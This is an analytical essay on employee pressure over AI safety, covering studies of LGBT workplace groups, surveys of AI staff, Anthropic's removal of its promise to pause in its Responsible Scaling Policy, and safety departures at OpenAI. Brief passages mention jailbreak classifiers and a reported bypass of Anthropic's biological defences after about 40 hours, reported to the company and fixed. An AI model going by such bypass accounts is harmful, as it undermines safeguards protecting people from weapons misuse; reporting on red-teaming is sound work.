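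An interviewer could do better by asking new employees which decision would make them resign, then interviewing them again if the company made it. Dated memos could show whether an employee's demands had shrunk, and former colleagues could say whether she still pushed for more in private. A smaller demand wouldn't prove absorption, since new evidence might have changed her mind. The charge would be most convincing if she lowered her demands each time the company refused them and found a new justification afterwards.

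A movement can cooperate with companies and still press them for more. Ghosh (2021), in *The Politics of Alignment and the ‘Quiet Transgender Revolution’*, studied how the American LGBT workplace movement dealt with Fortune 500 companies between 2008 and 2017. Once companies had accepted the general cause, the movement drew them into professional programmes and then used timed interventions to demand specific further changes. Much of this pressure came through a public rating of employers run by the Human Rights Campaign, an advocacy organisation. The rated companies could not promote or dismiss its staff. A tempered radical at an AI company lacks that independence, but she might benefit if outside groups rated her employer and raised their standards over time.

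### How employee groups won partner benefits

The best quantitative evidence on organised staff comes from campaigns for health insurance that covered employees' same-sex partners. Employee resource groups, which *Diversity Ideologies and Employee Resource Groups* (2026) describes as structures to support employees from particular social groups, often pressed for this coverage. At Ford in 1994, Alice McKeage and Rob Matras risked their jobs by coming out to the company and asking for the recognition other employee groups had. Their group started a year later. In 2000 Ford, General Motors and DaimlerChrysler jointly announced partner benefits.

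In *Effects of Movements and Opportunities on the Adoption of Same-Sex Partner Health*, Chuang, Church and Hu followed 933 large companies from 1990 to 2002, dropping each one once it offered same-sex partner health benefits. Their hazard model estimated how likely a company without the benefits was to adopt them in a given year. They measured each possible influence a year before the outcome, so a group that formed after a company adopted the benefits could not be counted as a cause. By their estimate, companies with an LGBT employee group adopted the benefits at 9.77 times the rate of similar companies without one.

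The multiple fell from 8.47 to 5.01 as donations to local advocacy organisations became more concentrated in a few of them, perhaps because strong outside organisations did some of the same work as the employee group. The estimate also depends on the choice of model. When Chuang and colleagues included all six terms that let a group's effect vary with its surroundings, the effect of having a group was no longer statistically significant. They attributed this to overlap between the variables and dropped four of the terms.

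They also coded 274 arguments about the benefits from newspaper articles. Companies adopted the benefits faster when other employers made practical arguments for them, for example that they helped with recruitment. Moral arguments had no detectable effect. This might encourage an incrementalist who presents safety as good business, but the arguments came from the press, and employees may have argued differently in meetings.

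A harder problem is that sympathetic managers may both tolerate an employee group and want to offer the benefits, so the group could appear to have caused a decision that managers already favoured. Chuang and colleagues tried to correct for this by first estimating how likely each company was to have a group, using facts such as its size and its state's laws. But they used the same facts in their main model and had no variable that would make a group more likely without also directly affecting the benefits, so the correction depends on the model's mathematical form.

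*CEO ideology as an element of the corporate opportunity structure* (Briscoe, Chin and Hambrick, 2014) used chief executives' political donations to measure their ideology, and found that LGBT employee groups were more likely to form under liberal chief executives between 1985 and 2004. The link was stronger where the chief executive had more power, where the workplace was more conservative, and in the movement's early years. Employees apparently considered how the chief executive would react before taking the risk of forming a group. The study didn't test whether the groups won anything.

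The same thing could distort the public record on AI companies. If safety staff organise mainly where they expect leadership to tolerate it, a company with many visible disputes may treat critics better than a quiet one does. Its leaders may also have been more willing to concede, which would make the dissenters look more powerful than they were.

Kellogg Insight's *What Drives Corporate Activism* describes a study of which companies signed public letters taking a stand. Neither the chief executive's ideology nor the employees' was independently related to signing. By contrast, *Why Do Corporations Engage in LGBT Rights Activism?* (2020) links employee groups at the largest American companies to public statements for LGBT rights where the workforce was highly educated. AI companies also have highly educated workforces, but a company gives up much less by making a supportive statement than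 by halting a model.

In *The Nixon-in-China Effect*, Briscoe and Safford (2008) examined how partner benefits spread among companies between 1990 and 2005. Mainstream companies adopted the benefits widely only after companies known for resisting activists had done so. The title refers to Richard Nixon, whose surprising visit to China in 1972 led other countries to open relations with it. When a company that usually resists activists grants a demand, executives elsewhere can conclude that the demand is no longer controversial.

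In companies prone to activism, an employee group made adoption more likely. In mainstream companies, it made the company more responsive to what others had already done, presumably because its members could point to those examples. By this logic, a safety commitment from a company known for dismissing such commitments would help staff elsewhere more than another one from a cautious company. But resistant companies may have changed course because public opinion was shifting, in which case mainstream companies might have followed anyway.

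Partner benefits were easier to win than a pause in training would be. They cost little because few employees signed up, and each company that offered them made it safer for the next to do so. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to rivals that keep training, which gives those rivals a reason not to pause. Companies may more readily copy an internal reporting channel or a common safety test, since these are more like partner benefits. These studies also provide little evidence on whether to refuse or compromise, because they recorded whether a group existed and what the company did, but not whether the group had turned down a lesser offer.

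### Surveys of AI company staff

Nobody appears to have published a sound survey of how many employees at leading AI companies would object to an unsafe decision or stop work over one. The largest recent survey of AI researchers mostly reached academics. For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues sent emails in mid-2024 to 99,516 people who had written AI papers. They reported a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey, but analysed only 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. Of these respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and the other 23% included government staff as well as people in industry.

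When the survey asked respondents what worried them most about AI, 3% named existential risk and 4% named alignment and control. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* adds that the 3% figure was about the same in industry as in academia. In a 2023 survey cited in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*, 73% of respondents expressed substantial or extreme concern about AI-enabled bioweapons. The same person could easily give both answers, because the first survey's question recorded only their main worry. O’Donovan and colleagues criticise the 2023 survey for asking researchers to estimate the probability of human extinction as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. Neither set of figures shows what a worried researcher would do.

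A more relevant survey is under way among staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It was developed with Coventry University by AIWI, a non-profit that works to protect AI company employees who raise concerns. The questions cover what concerns people might raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their companies evaluate concerns. AIWI plans to publish a report but has not yet released any results, sample size or response rate. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To weed out impostors, AIWI relies partly on how it recruits people and on trivial questions that only an insider could answer.

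A survey with many responses could still be misleading. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees and 200 of them are seriously worried about its safety decisions. If 30% of the worried employees respond and only 5% of the others do, 60 of the 100 responses would come from worried employees, three times their true share of the workforce. Fear of discovery could instead keep worried employees from responding, which would make the estimate too low.

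*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) notes that employees may censor themselves if everyone gains when the company releases a model or rises in value, and that confidentiality agreements may make them worry about breaking a contract. It recommends anonymous surveys and private interviews, but companies don't always welcome outsiders who contact their staff. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign that asked employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

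The available interviews suggest that some staff don't know or trust the channels they already have. One insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies* was "not well-informed about our company's whistleblowing procedures" and felt uncomfortable asking about them. AIWI has also collected 6 named and 16 anonymous cases of insiders who raised concerns. These cases can show what happened to people who spoke up, but not how common their experience is, because they leave out employees who kept quiet and those whose managers settled the matter privately.

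Other researchers have graded companies' written policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave xAI 75% for its "speak-up culture" because its framework promised anonymous reporting and protection from retaliation. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave several companies zero on whether they explicitly protect staff who report breaches of safety frameworks. These scores may not reflect how safe employees feel raising concerns, since employees may be afraid to use a well-written policy or may trust a manager even if the company has published nothing.

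Signature counts are also a poor measure of dissent. By 28 July 2026, 1,134 people had signed Pacing the Frontier (2026), a public statement by employees of leading AI companies, including 533 from Anthropic and 330 from OpenAI. Of all signatories, 267 withheld their names. Nobody knows how many employees read the statement and declined to sign. Anthropic's chief executive also signed, so employees there were hardly defying their employer by signing.

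A better survey would pick employees at random from each company, perhaps from professional networking profiles, without involving management. It would ask whether they had ever refused a task over safety, what partial commitment they would accept, and whether they would stop work alone or only with others. After a real dispute, the researchers could contact the same people again and count how many of those who had said they would stop work did so.

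## Anthropic's promise to pause and its removal

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the first policy of its kind from an AI company. Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind, but withdrew that promise in February 2026. Holden Karnofsky, an incrementalist who had helped invent such policies, led the change from inside the company. He had come to believe that a firm condition of the kind refusers want was making Anthropic's safety work worse. The best-documented resistance came from outside the company.

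### What Anthropic promised

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited degree. Each level required its own security and deployment measures. Anthropic wrote that it would "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could build models faster than it could follow the safety procedures for their level. It expected its main ASL-3 commitments to be "difficult, binding constraints".

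In a footnote, Anthropic said it would not count other companies' models as background risk when judging how much danger a model added. A catastrophic risk from those models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Anthropic also reserved the right to revise the policy. It expected to make "course corrections" to its levels and safeguards as it learned more, and it promised a formal process for making them. People later disagreed about whether dropping the pause was such a correction.

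The one narrow exception, as GovAI recounts, was that Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a bad actor was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help prevent it. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a comparison of company policies with government guidance, noted that the policy provided for contact with governments only in this case.

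In version 2.0 of the RSP, published in October 2024, Anthropic still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy catastrophically dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and it kept that sentence in version 2.2 in May 2025. But version 2.0 widened the exception, which had previously required a bad actor. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if any developer, including an ordinary competitor, passed one of its danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. In return, Anthropic said it would invest significantly in persuading the US government to act.

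Anthropic also loosened some specific commitments. According to its changelog, an early sign of autonomy that would have triggered ASL-3 safeguards became a "checkpoint" for further testing. In March 2025 the company dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. Two months later it excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers ASL-3 security had to stop. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that the relevant dangers didn't depend on theft. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change in the same month it first put ASL-3 protections into effect.

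### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It separated what Anthropic would do by itself from what it thought the whole industry should do, and moved the most demanding safeguards into the second category.

| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.0 (2024) | Version 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| When Anthropic stops | "before a model's capability level outstrips the Containment Measures" | Promises "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards | "delay AI development and deployment as needed", but only in two situations that depend on rivals |
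| What rivals' conduct changes | Exception for an "extreme emergency" | Exception if a rival is "on track to imminently pass" a threshold without equivalent safeguards | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" (the industry-wide recommendations) |
| Future safeguards | "commit to define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models" | Similar promise, dropped in version 2.1 | Safety goals that are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

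Anthropic must still delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. This duty ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic must then delay until its overall safety matches theirs. To judge whether either condition holds, Anthropic needs to know a good deal about other companies' secrets. Karnofsky conceded that these clauses mainly signalled intentions and that "both the downsides and upsides" were "pretty low".

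GovAI described the change as a shift in baseline. Under version 2.0, Anthropic began with strict safeguards, including protection of model weights against hackers working for governments, and could relax them if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. Under version 3.0, it begins with weaker safeguards and strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead. Anthropic promised to keep the ASL-3 protections already in place whatever its rivals did.

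Anthropic also introduced the Risk Reports, which it must publish every three to six months, and a Frontier Safety Roadmap. The roadmap lists safety goals, and the company publicly grades its own progress on them.

None of the next four versions restored the promise. In version 3.1, from April 2026, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate, even if the policy didn't require it. A company always has that freedom, so the clarification gave refusers nothing they could enforce. In version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, Anthropic repeats that it cannot commit to the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

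### Whether a lone pause helps

Anthropic attributed the rewrite to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer paused while the rest continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a post giving his own views, Karnofsky instead said he mainly wanted to fix design flaws. He said he had known for some time that regulation was unlikely, so the change wasn't a response to discovering this recently. He added that colleagues gave different accounts of what had changed because they had understood the original goals differently.

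But Karnofsky agreed with the company about pausing alone, and thought some companies close behind the leaders would see such a pause as an opportunity. The pause could also have been long. Anthropic's leadership saw a reasonable chance that within two years its models would have capabilities that, under the old policy, called for security against state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that security in time without halting development, potentially for years, or slowing it just as much.

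Karnofsky doubted that a company's pause would alarm the world into acting, which might have made the loss acceptable. His reason was the "grey zone", his term for a possibly long period in which a developer can no longer show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince anyone that it is dangerous. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-resourced randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. He expected a company that paused in such circumstances to look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals found it easier to recruit and raise money.

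GovAI was more hopeful that a pause would raise the alarm. It thought a pause would have credibly signalled that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and could have prompted action on the collective problem. A report in which a company admits to unacceptable risk and then justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. GovAI still largely agreed with Anthropic's reasons for removing the promise, because it thought the collective action problem was real. It was also less worried than others about losing the promise, partly because it had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause.

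A commenter on Karnofsky's post objected that he was judging the promise at the wrong moment. A credible promise to pause might have discouraged the race from starting, even if keeping it would be pointless once the race was under way. Similarly, the threat of nuclear retaliation may prevent an attack, even though retaliating does nothing for a country that has already been hit. But retaliation hurts the attacker, whereas a pause by Anthropic would help the rivals Karnofsky was worried about. The promise could influence only companies that would also have liked to slow down, and the commenter wasn't sure it would have worked even then.

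Another commenter argued that the grey zone seemed a reason for more caution, because if nobody can measure the risk well enough to persuade governments, Anthropic can't measure it well enough to know that its own models are safe. Karnofsky replied that he didn't regard flexible policies as more reckless than strict ones, because pausing was not the only way to reduce risk, or clearly the best. The two disagreed about whether Anthropic prevents more danger by staying near the front of the field than it creates by building the models, and neither offered evidence that could settle the question.

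Karnofsky didn't rule out Anthropic pausing on its own. He had written a private document on the circumstances that would justify a pause like that, but had very little confidence that he could turn them into a rule. They depended on things like the political climate and who would find the evidence convincing.

### Thresholds nobody wants to declare

Karnofsky's second argument was that the promise distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. The old policy would have required the company to slow down or stop once it declared that a model had crossed certain thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant capabilities, or that safeguards were on track. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls, but he argued that an honest report would be easier to write with no pause at stake.

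Anthropic had to make a difficult call of this kind two weeks before the rewrite. One threshold was the ability to fully automate an entry-level researcher's work. If a model crossed it, the company had to explain in detail how it had contained the risk of a model pursuing its own goals. On 10 February Anthropic announced that its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed the threshold. The company said that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and relied on assessments "more subjective than we would like". It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for stronger models. The episode supports Karnofsky's claim that the thresholds were hard to judge, but it doesn't show whether pressure affected Anthropic's judgment of Opus 4.6. Version 3.0 then replaced that threshold with a higher one.

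A critic in the comments thought Karnofsky had drawn the wrong lesson. The critic argued that if a company is tempted to play down danger to avoid a costly pause, that is a reason to doubt its ability to govern itself, and that Anthropic had responded by committing to less. Karnofsky replied that he meant psychological pressure, not orders from executives. He said people also feel pressure not to admit mistakes, and that this doesn't prove their organisation is badly run.

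Another remedy would have been to keep the consequence and let an outsider decide when a model had crossed the threshold. Karnofsky explained that Anthropic was wary even of binding itself to outside review, because a reviewer who made unreasonable claims about secret information would be hard to answer in public. Independent reviewers were also hard to find, since many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organisations and could become major donors to them. The company had voluntarily begun a review of its first report. It was required to complete one only if the report left out information that an outside researcher would consider important and covered a "highly capable" model, defined as one that could compress two years of AI progress into a single year.

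Anthropic therefore still has some of its old incentive not to declare a model highly capable, because doing so can oblige it to open its reasoning to an outsider or, if it has a clear lead, to delay. These obligations are much lighter than an open-ended pause. Since April the Long-Term Benefit Trust has also been able to request a review, but the company still makes the first judgement.

### Goals within reach

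Karnofsky's third argument was that people work harder towards a difficult goal they can reach than towards one they can't. His best example was Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to give help it should refuse. To meet the ASL-3 standard, researchers developed classifiers, separate programs that detect and block requests about chemical and biological weapons. Other staff had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them cheap to run, handle complaints from wrongly blocked customers and decide whom to exempt. Karnofsky believed these teams would never have coordinated so well without a public goal, though he was less sure that the goal deserved all the effort it received.

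The policy had more mixed effects on security. It led staff to work on limiting how quickly data could leave Anthropic's systems, which makes it harder to steal a model. Karnofsky worried that this had drawn attention away from many smaller weaknesses. Some staff thought the standard required protection against sophisticated employees with authorised access, while others thought it required much less.

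Preparations for the next level, ASL-4, had no such momentum. The goals were so far out of reach that staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the requirements wouldn't apply soon. Karnofsky compared this to a five-kilometre run, which he would finish faster by trying to beat his personal best than by trying to set a world record. For the Roadmap, his team asked the people who would do each piece of work whether they thought it was feasible.

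However, the jailbreak work happened under the old policy, when missing the standard could in principle have stopped a release. It shows that a demanding requirement can produce results, but not that people would have made the same effort without that penalty. Karnofsky thought most of the pressure had come from everyone knowing that leadership publicly supported the goal, and that a missed Roadmap target would still embarrass the company, annoy executives and count in performance reviews. He acknowledged that this was a weaker incentive than a halt to training and said he couldn't be confident it would work.

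Critics also disputed how much the jailbreak work had achieved. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, estimated that anyone could get past a model's defences in about ten hours. Another participant pointed out that his example concerned a chemical weapon, which the ASL-3 defences had not been designed to cover at the time. One of the people behind that example agreed, but said they had later found a way past the biological defences too, after roughly 40 hours of work, and that Anthropic had fixed it when they reported it.

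By April 2026 Anthropic had met two Roadmap goals. It had launched its planned "moonshot" security projects, and it had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Starting a project and writing a report are easier than securing a model, so meeting these goals is only slight evidence for Karnofsky's theory. GovAI suggested that Anthropic could have made the goals more credible by promising minimum staffing or spending for them.

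### Who relied on the promise

Habryka wrote under Karnofsky's post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company. He had been complaining that Anthropic was advancing AI capabilities despite what he understood as an earlier promise not to. He said they disputed this and told him the RSP was the explicit commitment he could hold the company to. Some said Anthropic was ready to pause if it couldn't protect its models from state-backed hackers. Habryka had answered that such protection was out of reach and that Anthropic would change the requirement before having to meet it.

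Habryka also cited an old exchange with Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic. Hubinger replied that Habryka had misread it. He said he had only been correcting someone's claim that the RSP didn't make clear when Anthropic would pause, and that whether Anthropic might later change the wording was a different question. Habryka compared this to a website that assures a worried user it will never share her private messages, then rewrites its privacy policy and shares them.

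Hubinger's defence is a reasonable account of what he literally said. But someone who asks when a company will pause usually wants to know what it will do, so an answer that covers only the policy's current wording is of little use to her. Karnofsky conceded that the policy had seemed like a binding promise and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. He said he would have proposed a far less ambitious first version if he had known people would treat it as a "sacred cow".

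Another commenter claimed that people had made career decisions based on the promise. Karnofsky suspected there was some truth in this, but he had seen few specifics about who had promised what and who had acted on it. He couldn't recall encountering such promises himself, though he had been at Anthropic for only about a year. No one in the discussion described joining Anthropic because of the promise to pause. Habryka's evidence about what employees told outsiders is stronger, but most of it is his own recollection.

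GovAI defended the withdrawal on grounds of honesty. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind when it had to pause, or kept it and used the escape clause, which would have given it an incentive to argue that its own models added little danger. GovAI thought the best option was to drop the promise openly and offer something in its place. Karnofsky similarly expected that if a company invoked an escape clause in the present climate, nobody would be alarmed, and rivals would learn that they could scrap safety promises once they became inconvenient.

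They could learn the same thing from Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. A promise offers no protection in the situation it was meant for if the company gives it up when keeping it looks too damaging. Karnofsky replied that Anthropic couldn't revise its policy whenever it liked, since he had begun pressing for the change in February 2025 and it took a year of hard work. Formally, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. In Schelling's terms, a commitment is as strong as the losses a company would suffer by abandoning it. Abandoning this one took a year's effort and lost Anthropic some people's trust, but a long pause would have been far more damaging to the company.

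### What rivals and regulators may copy

Eleven other companies had adopted similar frameworks by early 2026, many of them modelled on Anthropic's. GovAI worried that these companies would now drop their promises to pause without adding Risk Reports or Roadmaps. Karnofsky hoped they would copy all of Anthropic's changes. He thought little would be lost if the promises went, because he didn't believe any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. He expected a company with little interest in safety to abandon its promise as soon as it mattered. He preferred companies to compete over the quality of their published reports, which outsiders can compare.

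The rewrite may also affect Anthropic's legal obligations. A commenter on Karnofsky's post observed that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to have a safety framework and follow it. If the law mainly holds a company to its own framework, the company can reduce its obligations by promising less. Anthropic now uses a separate document to meet its legal duties, so the rewrite doesn't automatically reduce them. The same commenter noted that the European Union's code of practice is stricter, since developers who sign it agree to proceed only if they determine that the risks are acceptable.

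Karnofsky thought regulators might conclude from the change that the industry's talk of strict safeguards was empty, or that companies couldn't keep risks low without regulation. He considered both conclusions largely true and wrote, "We can't leave this up to the companies". A reader wished he had said so more prominently. Another participant, who said they had no authority to speak for Anthropic, listed what the company was already doing, including backing regulation, funding political groups that support it and opposing a ban on state AI laws. GovAI thought these efforts fell short. It reasoned that if only collective rules can make a pause safe for the company that pauses, as Anthropic argued, then Anthropic should be pressing harder for them.

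### The 2023 debate

When scaling policies first appeared, people who feared advanced AI disagreed about what to ask for. In his 2023 essay *We're Not Ready*, Karnofsky called the policies a good compromise. He hoped that broad agreement on the conditions for a pause would lead to regulation. Critics feared that a promise to pause later would replace a pause now. Habryka and others wanted to tell governments that progress was already too fast and to seek immediate restraints, such as limits on the computing power used to train a model.

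Karnofsky said in 2026 that he had never counted on a voluntary pause, and the record mostly supports him. METR's original description of scaling policies, which he helped develop, allowed a company to continue if rivals raced ahead, provided it openly admitted that its scaling was no longer safe. His 2024 paper on if-then commitments also discussed escape clauses. But the same paper described the basic commitment as one to delay development if necessary, as a commenter correctly noted, so readers had some reason to expect a delay.

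His hopes for regulation have mostly not been met so far. Laws now require companies to have safety policies, but he thinks no government has come close to requiring a pause under certain conditions. Hubinger said the case for scaling policies had always depended heavily on their becoming regulation, which he now considered extremely unlikely. The prediction that the policies would push companies to do more safety work has been more accurate, at least for jailbreaks.

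The critics were right that Anthropic wouldn't keep the promise if doing so seemed to require too great a sacrifice. Habryka's specific forecast about the security requirement came true. One participant who had disagreed with him wrote that Habryka's view had "aged better than mine", but still rejected some of its implications. Habryka overstated his case when he said that no company had signed on to if-then commitments, since METR had counted nine companies with conditions for halting deployment.

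It is much harder to show that scaling policies displaced a real pause. Habryka estimated that about 60% of the field's talent and funding had moved to work on conditional commitments and the tests they needed. Others thought this far too high, and he later accepted that he had overstated it, attributing perhaps 15% to 20% of Anthropic's work to the RSP's priorities. It is also unclear whether a campaign for immediate restraint would have succeeded. Karnofsky had seen almost no political interest in one. Habryka pointed to proposals to halt the building of data centres and to SB 1047, a California bill on developers' liability that the governor vetoed in 2024. These proposals show that some politicians were interested, but they do not show that a campaign with more people would have succeeded.

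They also disagreed about whether an early pause was desirable. Karnofsky thought a global pause in 2023 would have been worse than one at the point the original RSP implied, because it would have prevented almost no additional risk and deprived researchers of chances to study more capable models. Habryka expected a short early pause to make later ones easier, though he didn't think it would have been useful in itself.

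### Moderates in the race

Some critics object to more than the rewrite. The title of one essay, *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists*, accuses people who presented themselves as the careful ones of helping to speed up AI. On this view, the RSP made it respectable for people worried about AI to work at a company that was racing to build it, and removing the promise only exposed what the company had already been doing.

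Commenters on Karnofsky's post supplied several parts of the case. One said that early investors had believed Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, when he told them the company wouldn't advance the frontier. Another argued that caution describes what a company does, so a cautious developer that matches a reckless one's pace is no longer cautious. A third complained that Karnofsky treated the race as a fact of nature and ignored Anthropic's part in creating it. Another commenter listed more than 20 researchers at Anthropic who had previously worked on safety elsewhere, and one thought the company had massively harmed the supply of safety researchers for everyone else.

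A commenter was also astonished that people could discuss Karnofsky's argument at length without mentioning what he and his wife, Anthropic president Daniela Amodei, stood to gain financially. Their financial interest is a good reason to check his claims about what happened inside the company, though few outsiders can. It doesn't show that his reasoning about rivals is wrong, and GovAI, whose first reaction was "rather negative", reached similar conclusions.

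The charge depends partly on what would have happened without Anthropic. If other companies would have built equally capable models just as quickly, Anthropic added little to the race and supported some safety work. If its models led OpenAI and Google to move faster, it helped create the pressure that it later cited as its reason for dropping the promise. Karnofsky replied that a company with good prospects of winning is more credible when it proposes that everyone stop, much as a chess player with the better position is the one who can offer a draw. That argument justifies staying near the front only if the company eventually proposes a stop.

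### Disagreement inside the company

Far less is known about the argument among Anthropic's staff. Karnofsky reported a fair amount of discussion, particularly within the company, about whether the Roadmap would be as powerful as the old commitments. He also received many questions about how the change would look to different audiences, but didn't say how many came from colleagues. He named nobody who opposed the new policy and didn't say whether anyone had threatened to resign over it. He spent a year pressing for the policy, which could mean that colleagues resisted it, or only that a complete rewrite took a long time to draft and approve.

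Hubinger's position shows why supporters of the old promise may not have opposed the new policy. He had publicly defended the RSP's conditions for pausing, but he accepted their removal because he had valued them as a way to get regulation and no longer expected them to lead to it. An employee who thought it wrong to train a dangerous model regardless of what rivals did would not have had this reason to accept the change, but no one in the discussion identified themselves as an employee with that view.

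The participant who disclaimed any authority to speak for Anthropic described one limit that staff might enforce. They wrote that "easily a dozen people" would quit and blow the whistle if the company hid serious evidence of danger to avoid regulation. That is a guess about colleagues, but employees are now better placed to notice concealment, because version 3.0 requires Anthropic to share its unredacted Risk Reports with all staff who have regular clearance. If the company admits in a report that the danger is high and keeps training anyway, they will have nothing secret to reveal.

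## Departures and dismissals at OpenAI

Anthropic was founded by people who left OpenAI after a dispute. Since then, OpenAI has lost safety staff through resignations, dismissals and the closure of their teams. In November 2023, nearly all of its employees threatened to leave, which made the board reverse its firing of Sam Altman within days. Smaller groups have won better exit terms and some access for outside assessors, mostly with help from people outside the company.

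### The group that founded Anthropic

Dario Amodei, who led OpenAI's research, left in December 2020. His sister Daniela, who ran safety and policy, also left, as did several of the people who had built the GPT-3 language model. In 2021 they founded Anthropic. They have since said they didn't trust OpenAI's leadership to take safety seriously enough as models became more powerful. Dario Amodei has said it seemed more productive to try out his own vision than to keep arguing with someone else's.

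The staff who left OpenAI to found Anthropic haven't published any demands they may have made before leaving. They had plenty of leverage because they were hard to replace and investors were willing to fund them, but they resemble the researcher in the exit and voice game whose outside offer is so good that she leaves without protesting. OpenAI wished them well and hired other people, including Jan Leike from DeepMind, who arrived in January 2021 to lead its alignment work. A year after the split, OpenAI had dropped its GPT-3 waiting list for developers and Anthropic had raised $124 million, and by 2023 both companies were selling chatbots.

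This is the clearest split among AI developers, and it doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI down. Later dissenters there could move to a well-paid job at a company that shared their worries, which made a threat to leave more believable and also made leaving more attractive than a long fight.

### The letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* summarises later reporting that Altman had allegedly misled one director into believing that another wanted a third removed. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and also a director, had reportedly listed 20 occasions when he thought Altman had misled executives.

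Three days later most of the staff had signed a letter demanding that the whole board resign and reinstate Altman. They wrote that they might otherwise leave for Microsoft, which had offered all of them jobs. Eventually 95% of employees signed. The directors agreed the next evening to reinstate Altman, and three of the four who had dismissed him left the board.

A year after the board fired him, Sam Altman's position at OpenAI was stronger than before. Investors valued the company at $157 billion, and he had regained his board seat in March 2024 after an investigation found that his conduct "did not mandate removal". The Washington Post reported that employees had no confidential way to give the investigators information.

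Transformer noted that Leike and three other employees known for their concern about AI safety appeared not to have joined the majority in signing, though Leike did call on the board to resign. All four had left by the following May. Because Transformer found the four among people who had already left, their departures don't establish that there was a purge or a quiet faction. Other employees may have declined to sign and stayed for years.

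### The end of Superalignment

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the company's computing power. Both leaders resigned in May 2024. Sutskever did not complain and said he expected OpenAI to build safe AI. Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and that he had reached a breaking point after a long disagreement about priorities.

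Leike had a senior post, a public promise from OpenAI and enough of a reputation that his departure would embarrass the company, but he still couldn't get the computing power. Within days of his resignation OpenAI closed the team and said it was spreading the work across its research groups. John Schulman, a co-founder who took over much of Leike's role, left for Anthropic that August. A year after the resignations Leike was leading alignment research at Anthropic and Sutskever was running a company of his own.

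The two were part of a longer run of exits. Transformer counted eight safety-minded people who had left in about four months, but they didn't leave together or for one stated reason. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance, quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as it neared human-level AI. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov over alleged leaks, though according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*, it was unclear what they were accused of leaking. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believed OpenAI had really fired him for taking security worries to the board.

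### Exit agreements and the Right to Warn

Kokotajlo gave up his equity so that he could criticise OpenAI after he left. Reporters then found that, under the company's exit papers, departing employees could lose their vested shares if they refused to sign a promise never to disparage it. This time the pressure on OpenAI came mostly from embarrassment. Newsday reported that anger on social media led OpenAI to release all its former employees from the agreements.

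OpenAI conceded quickly, probably for reasons that had little to do with AI safety. It gave up almost nothing by dropping the clause. The clause threatened every employee's valuable shares, including those of employees with no interest in alignment, and every recruit could now read about it.

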